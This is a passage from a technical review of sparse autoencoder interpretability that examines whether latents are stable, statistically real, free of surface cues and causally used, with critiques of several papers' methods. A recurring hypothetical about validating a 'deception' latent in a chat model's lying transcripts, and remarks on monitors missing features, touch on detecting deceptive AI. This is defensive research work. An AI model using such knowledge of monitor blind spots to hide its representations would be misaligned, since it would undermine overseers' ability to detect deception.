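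By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. A different seed can't explain most of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. These SAEs used an activity penalty and many were small, which may be why 94% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

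The remaining latents in the larger SAE mostly represented information already in the smaller SAE, but in a different form. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of the smaller SAE's latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE, fewer latents were usually active.

The second experiment tested whether latents have parts, as the "Einstein" latent did. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a larger SAE. It used about four meta-latents to rebuild each direction. For example, it split a "rugby" latent into sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared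 with 20% by guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries contain many combinations of what small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the decomposition can't rule out that the model has a real rugby feature that happens to lie near the features for sport and Ireland. The two experiments do show that no dictionary size in this range was both complete and free of combinations. The number of possible combinations may also help explain why the overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow.

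### Latents found only once

When Paulo and Belrose increased the number of SAEs to nine, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other SAEs. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. Those that rarely return could be noise, or could come from a set of possible latents much larger than any one dictionary.

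Many latents that appear in only one of the two SAEs have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test where the average was 0.72. The latent it was matched with in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but an interpretable latent can easily be missing from a particular run. However, the experiments on untrained networks showed that a good description doesn't establish that a latent belongs to the model.

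Gerasimov and colleagues offer better evidence that the unstable latents are not just noise. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space. A smaller subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one SAE also captured those of another.

The same pattern appeared in synthetic data with known features. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, even though the features were real, because many different sets of directions can span the same plane and each run learned a different set.

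A latent from such a region responds to something in the model, but its exact direction, and perhaps its label, depends on the seed, so it is a doubtful basis for a precise claim. A circuit built from these latents may also change when the SAE is retrained.

Suppose latent 4,117, the "deception" latent, has no counterpart in four new SAEs. The chat model may still represent deception, because lies may be rare in the training text and latents that rarely fire match poorly between dictionaries. The team could next test whether a few latents in each new dictionary jointly separate the same lies from honest answers, and whether their directions span roughly the same subspace across dictionaries. If both hold, the team could report a subspace associated with lying, but not a single deception feature.

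Unstable latents seem to matter less on average. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. A researcher with limited time therefore has reason to start with the stable latents.

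### Latents found every time

Changing the seed leaves the data, the SAE design and the training loss the same. Most of these experiments also kept the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matches more likely. Any of these shared conditions can cause the same fault in every run. For example, if merging "red" and "triangle" lowers the loss, it does so whatever the starting weights, so a red-triangle latent could appear in every run without being a feature of the model.

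Lim and colleagues found that they could predict a latent's stability from a single SAE. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Isolated latents returned less often. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts. But splitting or tiling would also produce crowds of similar latents, so a high rate of return doesn't show that the latents divide a region the way the model does.

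The seed test gains support from a control in which Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few latents were stable, although the SAEs could still achieve high auto-interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the scores might not have done. The result covers one model and one SAE design, and it shows that the stable latents depended on GPT-2's training but not that each one matches a feature.

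*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda's replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, gives the clearest example of a recurring artefact. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. The direction recurred in a second SAE trained with a different seed: the average encoder directions of the rare latents in the two SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

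Nanda first guessed that the direction reflected something true about the model, since it had appeared twice. But the passages that activated it had no evident theme, and removing the whole group barely affected the SAE's performance. When Nanda prevented the latents from using that direction, the next SAE formed a similar group around a new one. A commenter proposed that these latents were dying. If training pushes a latent to be active as rarely as possible, there may be one best direction for staying inactive, and all the dying latents would move towards it.

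Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later gave a more specific account. Some of the model's neurons are weakly active on all text, and because the SAE subtracts a fixed offset before encoding, they supply a nearly constant input to every latent. Training can then suppress a latent by giving those neurons weights of the opposite sign, which works like an extra negative offset. The latents in the group had never learned a useful direction to write, and the activity penalty was shutting them down. This account explains both the shared direction and its return with a new seed, but Anthropic called the note preliminary, so the question isn't fully settled.

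The result also depended on which direction Nanda compared, because these latents had nearly identical encoder directions but scattered decoder directions. They would have looked almost perfectly stable in a test based only on encoders, but would have scored poorly on PW-MCC, which compares decoder directions. They would also have failed Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires both directions to match.

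Even that rule can't detect a fault that produces the same two directions in every run. A recurring latent could also come from a peculiarity of the model, such as the massive activations that some models produce at a few positions. To look for faults in the SAE's training, researchers have to change the conditions that the seeds share, for example by using different text, replacing the activity penalty with a top-*k* rule, or removing the offset before the encoder. A latent that still appears after those changes is less likely to be a product of the original text, penalty, or offset.

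## Is a latent's link to a task real, or due to chance or a surface cue?

A latent can reappear in every retrained dictionary and still be unrelated to the task researchers are studying. When they select the latents whose activity differs most between two sets of texts, some will differ by chance, and others because one set contains words the other lacks.

Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, none related to the task, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level. About 1,638 will pass (32,768 × 0.05). The best of them will look strongly linked to the task, because the smallest of 32,768 random p-values is typically about 0.00003.

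### Correcting for the number of tests

Holm's correction is a standard remedy that makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and works down the list, accepting the *i*-th as long as

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m-i+1}$$

where α is usually 0.05. The first failure ends the list. This keeps the probability of even one false hit at or below α, however the latents are correlated.

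In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used the correction to study why GPT-2 small, an early language model, sometimes fails at indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated 300 prompts, varying the names, the place and the object given. GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then tested, for each of an SAE's 24,576 latents, whether its average activity near the end of the prompt differed between failures and successes.

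The first p-value on the list had to be below about two in a million, and 146 latents passed. The strongest, latent 17,491, had an average activity of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Its public label refers to encryption and security keys. This suggested that GPT-2 was representing ordinary keys as cryptographic ones, and that this disrupted its choice of name.

One of the eight possible objects in the prompts was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned them, but on only 19 of the other 255. Latent 17,491 barely activated on those other prompts, so it was detecting the word "keys" rather than failure in general. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the "keys" prompts, only five latents passed. Part of that drop reflects lost statistical power, since differences are harder to detect with 19 failures than with 61. But the effects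 also shrank, and the largest Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread) fell from 2.93 to about 1.40.

The association between these latents and failure was not a chance result of running 24,576 tests, which Holm's correction guards against. But the test treats the 300 prompts as independent, although 45 of them share a word that GPT-2 handles badly. Any latent that detects this word will pass, whether or not it contributes to the failures.

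In one of three follow-up tests, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated latent 17,491 at every position in the "keys" prompts. If the latent had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a change of one prompt out of 45. This rules out the simplest causal explanation, that this latent alone causes the failures at that layer. The failures could still come from an earlier layer or from several latents together. The second possibility is plausible because the ten strongest latents had nearly equal effect sizes, from 2.66 to 2.93, and the test removed only one.

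The next test compared the SAE with the raw activations. A classifier that used all 768 activation values predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, while one that used the 100 strongest latents reached 0.927. Latent 17,491 alone reached 0.839. The SAE therefore made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction. Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts, including those later used to test the classifier, which would favour the SAE.

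Finally, they ran the analysis with five random seeds, which changed the prompts but not the SAE. GPT-2 failed on between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts in every run. Latent 17,491 ranked first in only one run, while latent 7,536 ranked first in two, and latents 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. Those other three latents were already among the five strongest in the original run, so the new prompts mostly reordered a group of near ties. The finding that GPT-2 has trouble with "the keys" is therefore reliable, but a claim about one particular latent would have depended on which prompts the researchers generated.

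### Comparing each latent with a synthetic twin

Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm's correction because they planned to interpret each surviving latent by hand, and a single false hit would waste effort or mislead them. A team running a broader search may accept a few false hits to find more real ones, and can control the false discovery rate instead.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method, to test whether a latent's link to a task is real. The method gives every latent a synthetic twin that resembles it but carries no extra information about the task. If a latent is no more useful than its twin, there is no evidence that it matters.

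Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The method needs more examples than latents, so the analysis kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity. This choice did not use the sentiment labels, which would have given the latents an advantage over their twins before the test began.

The twins have to meet two conditions. Exchanging any group of latents with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the twins must be independent of the label once the real latents are known. Enkhbayar approximated the first condition by treating the latents as if they followed a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Each twin is a weighted combination of the real latents plus fresh random noise. If $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between latents *i* and *j*, the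 twins satisfy

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde X_i,\tilde X_j)=\Sigma_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_i,\tilde X_j)=\Sigma_{ij}\ \ (i\neq j), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_j,\tilde X_j)=\Sigma_{jj}-s$$

A twin therefore has the same relationships with the other latents as the original. The number *s* controls how much the twin differs from the original. The second condition holds because the procedure doesn't use the labels to make the twins.

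The next step is to fit one classifier to all 1,024 columns, the 512 latents and their 512 twins. It predicts sentiment with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The statistic for latent *j* compares the size of its weight with that of its twin:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A large positive value favours the real latent. If a latent is irrelevant and the twins are correct, exchanging the two changes nothing, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have strongly positive values by luck. The knockoff+ rule chooses the smallest threshold *t* for which

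$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where *q* is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 latents reached it. The rule allows at most 11 latents at or below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is 0.101. Because of the extra 1 in the numerator, any selection at this rate must include at least ten latents, even if no latent has a strongly negative value, so the rule isn't suited to a claim about two or three latents.

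### What the 129 selected latents show

The guarantee applies to an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of the discoveries in any single run can be false. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this for a single run.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the twins. Model-X knockoffs make no assumption about how the label depends on the latents, but they require knowing the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar writes that the method doesn't assume normality, but the abstract makes the guarantee conditional on a Gaussian model. That model fits SAE latents poorly, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. Latent 26,371, which had the third-highest *W*, was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A Gaussian twin would be non-zero on practically every input and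 negative on many. Swapping the two would be easy to detect, so an irrelevant latent may not be equally likely to beat its twin or lose to it. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

Shuffling the sentiment labels would be a partial check. Every latent selected after shuffling would be a false discovery, so the procedure should select any latents in no more than about one run in ten. If it selected latents more often than that, the twins would be inadequate.

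The paper also concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure does not follow, because the test may have missed some relevant latents. One reason it could miss them is that *s* can't exceed twice the smallest variance among the 512 latents. The published algorithm centres the latents but does not put them on a common scale, so one latent with a small variance limits *s* for all of them. If *s* were 0.01, a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.99 with its twin, and the classifier would have trouble distinguishing the two.

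Redundancy can hide relevant latents. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what all the other latents provide. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, the test may select only one or neither. The ten strongest latents in the GPT-2 experiment may have been redundant in this way. The 25% figure also doesn't describe the whole dictionary, since the 512 latents were the most active 1.6% of it.

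Choosing latents by their *W* guarantees a gap in *W* between selected and rejected latents, so the large gap that Enkhbayar cites as evidence of real signal (Cohen's *d* of 1.79) is weak evidence. Separating the top quarter of values in a single bell curve from the rest would give a *d* of about 2.5. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, because it was measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier. By a rough calculation, an unpenalised linear fit to 1,024 columns of pure noise would classify about 70% of its own 4,096 training examples correctly.

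The paper interprets latents with strongly negative values as misleading, capturing spurious relationships. The lowest five ranged from −0.445 to −0.297. But irrelevant latents should produce some negative values, and the threshold rule uses these to estimate the number of false discoveries. The twins also contain random noise, so a new set could give different latents the lowest values. To call a latent misleading, a researcher would need to find that it repeatedly scores below newly drawn twins, and then test it on other data.

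Enkhbayar acknowledges that even a perfect knockoff test would establish only that a latent is associated with the label. A latent for the word "dreadful" could predict negative reviews even if the model didn't use that latent. In the GPT-2 experiment, a "keys" latent could also pass the test, because its activity predicts failure.

The team with the "deception" latent has only forty transcripts, so it would have to reduce its 16,384 latents to fewer than forty before using this version of the method. Keeping only the most active latents would probably discard one that responds to something as uncommon as lying. The team would do better to collect more transcripts, or to use the current set to choose a few candidates and a second set to test them.

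### Reasoning latents and the words of reasoning

More data would not rule out a surface cue, because a cue that accompanies the behaviour in the first thousand texts will usually do so in the next thousand. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for latents that researchers associate with reasoning. A model's written reasoning uses words such as "wait", "therefore" and "first" much more than ordinary text does, so a latent that only detects "wait" would distinguish the two very well.

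They give a theoretical reason why an SAE might favour such cues. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. Suppose also that the dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each direction. An activity penalty of weight λ then reduces every latent's activity by λ/2 and switches off those that were smaller than that. The cue loses only λ/2. The rest is spread so thinly that most of it disappears, and the expected squared length that survives is at most

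$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and λ be 0.2. The cue latent's activity falls from 1 to 0.9. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, and about 15% of its squared length survives. If it is spread over 900 directions, only about 0.04% survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-*k* SAEs.

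However, the model depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If different pieces of reasoning shared such a direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theory therefore explains how an SAE could keep a cue instead of the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that this happens. Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

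They took 1,000 texts from each of three collections: written reasoning about hard mathematics problems, written reasoning about general questions, and ordinary web text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens, recorded each latent's highest activity on each text, and kept up to 100 latents with the largest Cohen's *d*. Each candidate also had to remain significant after correction for multiple testing, so chance was an unlikely explanation for the differences.

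The candidates depended heavily on the collection. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists of 100 shared 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should appear on both.

To test for surface cues, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each candidate latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. The simplest version put three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting words or short phrases and classified each latent by its strongest effect. If that effect had a *d* below 0.2 or was not significant, the latent counted as context-dependent.

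The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for a sample of the context-dependent latents. Given the passages that activated a latent, Gemini proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that avoided the pattern. The researchers ran these through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half the highest activation seen on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature.

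| Model | Candidates that inserted words shifted (*d* of at least 0.2) | Candidates shifted strongly (*d* of at least 0.8) | Context-dependent latents examined | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, three layers | 45 to 83% | 23 to 54% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, three layers | 72 to 90% | 39 to 66% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59 to 77% | 25 to 46% | 40 | 0 |
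| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 to 83% | 26 to 37% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43 to 46% | 6 to 8% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43 to 56% | 1 to 2% | 40 | 0 |

The main experiment used the first three models. None of the 248 latents examined passed, and Gemini classed 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. According to the abstract, inserted words activated 45 to 90% of candidates. That range includes candidates whose activation shifted only slightly, and few candidates in the Gemma 2 models responded strongly.

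A small shift does not show that words explain everything a latent does. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, inserting words raised the candidates' mean activity on ordinary text from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on mathematical reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the reasoning texts. Words apparently explain much of the activity of some latents and less of others. A genuine reasoning latent might also respond somewhat to "therefore", since the word is fair evidence of reasoning.

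The counterexamples are more informative about individual latents. Latent 14,872 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was active on a text that worked out how to divide 17 sweets between two children, using phrases such as "I should consider". It was inactive when Gemini rewrote the same division without the first person. It was also active on a passage about setting an alarm clock where the writer announced each step in advance. "First-person planning" describes this latent much better than "reasoning" does.

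The alarm-clock passage is a debatable counterexample, because working out which button to press is arguably simple reasoning. The paraphrase is a stronger one, since it contains the same arithmetic. But both kinds of counterexample test whether a latent tracks reasoning in the text the model reads. A model can read a worked solution without doing the calculation, or calculate something the text doesn't spell out, so a latent for the model's own reasoning might fail this test.

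Zero out of 248 could also mean the standard is too strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind for each latent, and it also gave the final verdict. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on latents already known to represent a concept, so the results don't show how often a genuine latent would pass.

They also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three of the top latents, adding each one at twice its highest observed activity. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems went from 26.7% without steering to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three latents. On difficult science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. None of the latents improved accuracy, as a reasoning latent might be expected to. The falls don't show that the latents are involved in reasoning either,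 because adding a vector that large may disrupt the model whatever its direction, and the experiment didn't test random directions for comparison.

The experiments make it doubtful that a large difference in activity identifies a single latent for reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, they do not settle whether models represent reasoning across many latents or in latents that combine it with a cue.

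### A task that word detectors can solve

The same problem affects tests of whether latents are useful. Marks and colleagues used their circuits to remove gender bias from a classifier, with a method called SHIFT. The classifier labeled short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset as describing either a nurse or a professor. In its training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, it was right only 63% of the time.

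SHIFT finds the latents that most affect the classifier, and a person then picks out those that seem irrelevant to the task. In Pythia-70M, ablating 55 latents related to gender raised accuracy to 88.5%. Further training raised it to 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. This looked like evidence that SAE latents separate the concept of gender from that of profession.

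The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to support that conclusion. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE on the token embeddings, where the model has not yet combined any words. These ten can detect "she" or "Mrs", but nothing that depends on context. The post compares the effects of ablating different groups of latents, without further training. It also includes a classifier trained without an SAE on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handles worst.

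| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 latents | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, use no SAE | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The classifier in the last row used layer 1 of the model. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave 86.5% accuracy, slightly below SHIFT. A dictionary of only word detectors could do well on this task at either layer, so success on Bias in Bios doesn't show that a latent represents gender as a concept.

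The 45 later latents raised accuracy from 63% to 84% by themselves, but they may also have been responding to gendered words. One commenter accepted the criticism and worried that SHIFT might be equivalent to deleting words, and so fail wherever deletion does. They considered the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that the method would work more generally. SHIFT does have one advantage over deleting words, which is that researchers don't need to know the cue in advance, because a list of influential latents can reveal one that nobody had noticed.

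The team with the "deception" latent could make the same comparison by training a simple classifier on word counts from its transcripts and measuring how well it separates lies from honest answers. If the classifier does as well as latent 4,117, the team can't tell from these transcripts whether the latent tracks deception or the vocabulary of the instructions. The team would then need new transcripts in which the honest answers follow similarly worded instructions, so that wording no longer predicts which answers are lies.

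## Does the latent fire when its concept is present, and does the output depend on it?

A latent with a real link to a task may still be inactive in many cases where its concept is present, and the model's output may not depend on it. A close match between the latent's direction and a feature doesn't rule out either problem, because an SAE uses separate weights to determine when a latent is active and what it writes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests for both problems in latents that match known features. It shows clearly how a near-perfect match can fail, but its percentages are weak evidence of how common these faults are in language models, because it is a single-author preprint and most of its results come from a toy model.

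### Three measurements of a matched latent

The toy model compresses 32 feature values, **x**, into eight dimensions and then tries to restore them:

$$\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs. The training loss weights some features more than others, and the model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained top-*k* SAEs with 128 latents on **h** and matched each feature *i* to the latent *j* whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. A feature counted as recovered if this similarity was at least 0.90.

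The fired fraction is the share of inputs containing only feature *i* on which latent *j* is active:

$$\text{fired}_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|f_j(\mathbf{h}_n)|>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

If a latent never fires on inputs that contain its concept, ablating it can't change anything on those inputs. A high firing rate on them doesn't show that the latent is specific to the concept, because a latent that is active on every input also has a rate of 1.

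Ablation specificity uses the same inputs. Bal sets latent *j* to zero, passes the SAE's reconstruction through the model's output step, and divides the average fall in output *i* by the average change in all the other outputs:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat x_i-\hat x_i^{\,(f_j=0)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{m\neq i}\big|\hat x_m-\hat x_m^{\,(f_j=0)}\big|}$$

A value near 1 means that the ablation affects the target no more than anything else.

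Steering specificity works in the other direction. The inputs lack feature *i*, and Bal forces latent *j* to a fixed size *c*, with the sign $s_{ij}$ of its cosine similarity with the feature. Bal describes the measure in words, which correspond to

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat x_i^{\,(f_j=s_{ij}c)}-\hat x_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{m\neq i}\big|\hat x_m^{\,(f_j=s_{ij}c)}-\hat x_m\big|}$$

The sign of the value matters. Bal's first version always used a positive value, so when a test latent pointed in the opposite direction to its feature, the output ReLU clipped the result and the measured effect was exactly zero, even though the latent could move the feature.

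### One latent for two opposite features

Features 1 and 8 have almost exactly opposite directions in the toy model, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Two features that rarely occur together can share a dimension this way, one using the positive side and the other the negative side. Latent 78 was the best match for both.

Suppose features 1 and 8 point exactly along **w** and −**w**, and the latent both reads and writes along **w**. The latent's activity is ReLU(**w** · **w**) = 1 when feature 1 is present with strength 1, and ReLU(−**w** · **w**) = 0 when feature 8 is. The absolute cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the feature's direction is 1 in both cases.

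The measurements fit this account. Latent 78 fired on every input with feature 1, and its ablation specificity was 535. It never fired on inputs with feature 8, despite a cosine similarity of 0.9997, so its ablation specificity there was zero. But forcing the latent to a negative value writes −**w**, the direction of feature 8, and this had a steering specificity of 310.

Bal calls a latent read-inert for a feature if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present, and write-inert if forcing the latent doesn't change the feature's output. Latent 78 is read-inert but not write-inert for feature 8. A monitor built on it would never detect feature 8, but a researcher could use it to steer that feature by setting its activity to a negative value, which the SAE never produces by itself.

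The matching rule may partly explain this result. Since activities can't be negative, latent 78 cannot reconstruct feature 8, so any reconstruction of that feature must come from other latents. One of them might point along −**w** with a slightly lower cosine similarity than latent 78, and a rule that ignores signs would not select it. A read-inert match therefore doesn't show that the SAE missed the feature. Researchers could check by matching again with the sign included.

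### How many matches were inert?

Bal compared a good SAE (*k* = 4) with a deliberately degraded one (*k* = 13). Inputs contained fewer than two features on average, so 13 active latents were far too many.

In the first experiment, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 represented features (77%) in the degraded SAE. The paper's abstract cites this 77% and describes the features as having passed the 0.90 threshold, but the text names only one that did, at 0.92. Most of the 17 can't have passed, because this SAE recovered only about 11% of the features, or two or three out of 22. By a rough calculation, 128 random directions in eight dimensions would also recover about 11%. So most of the features counted in the 77% had no good match. The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but the matched latents for two of them (9%) never fired.

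Bal then repeated the experiment with a fixed random seed and stricter control over the order of the computer's calculations:

| | Good SAE (*k* = 4) | Degraded SAE (*k* = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

All five inert matches involved opposite pairs like features 1 and 8. Bal calls this structural inertness, because it follows from the arrangement of the model's features and better SAE training would not remove it. When Bal ran the same code on Windows, the degraded SAE had 19 recovered features and four inert ones. The extra feature had a cosine similarity of 0.924 and no opposite partner. Its latent apparently ranked just below the 13 most active, which Bal calls competitive inertness.

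The degraded SAE's recovery rate rose from about 11% to 82% between the two experiments. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that ended at different weights, but the second experiment included only one run of each SAE, so nobody can tell how typical either result is. In *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post about the first experiment, mohamed_bal (2026) says that it is "not a claim about production SAEs".

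A later check on GPT-2 small used a published SAE and 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography. Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the matching latent for one of them never fired. One in seven is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from below 1% to about 58%. Eight prompts also give a coarse measure of firing, since a latent that fires on 30% of suitable prompts would fire on none of the eight about 6% of the time.

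### Latents that drop out after a rewording

Competition for places matters more in real text, where many latents have similar scores. A top-*k* SAE can switch a latent off because others overtook it, even if the latent's own score has barely changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents survive when a text is reworded. The sensitivity of latent *i* is

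$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

where $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the latent is active on text *x*, and *x′* is a paraphrase of *x*.

They trained SAEs of three widths on layer 8 of GPT-2, each with three values of *k*. For rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as *k* increased, so it was again a poor indicator of sensitivity.

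Most of the latents that became inactive after the paraphrase had been close to the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of active latents became inactive, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. One latent fell from rank 128, the last active place, to rank 155, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content.

Part of the decline may follow from the definition, because a larger *k* admits weaker activations. These are the easiest to lose, so the average can fall even if strong activations stay just as reliable. Still, the result complicates the advice to raise L0. A higher L0 often gave cleaner latents in the experiments on mixing and absorption, but it gave less dependable ones here.

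Huang and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training loss that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, rare-latent sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was smaller on a Qwen model, from 0.929 to 0.946, and there was no gain on Gemma-2-9B.

Sensitivity is only an indirect measure of whether a latent fires when its concept is present, partly because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, although the SAE had been trained on individual tokens. The team with the "deception" latent could run a more direct paraphrase test by rewording its lying transcripts, confirming that the lies remain, and counting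 how often latent 4,117 still fires.

### A large ablation effect can come from the SAE

When a latent does fire, researchers often judge its importance by how much worse the model predicts text after they ablate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents ranked highest by this measure were among the least reproducible in several models. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

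The cause is massive activations, a small number of extremely large values that many language models produce at a few token positions. They can make a single direction account for most of the variation in a layer (70% to 99.9% in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied). The SAE must reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

For example, let **v** be the dominant direction and **u** any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents could write

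$$\mathbf{d}_1=0.3\,\mathbf{v}+0.954\,\mathbf{u},\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=0.3\,\mathbf{v}-0.954\,\mathbf{u}$$

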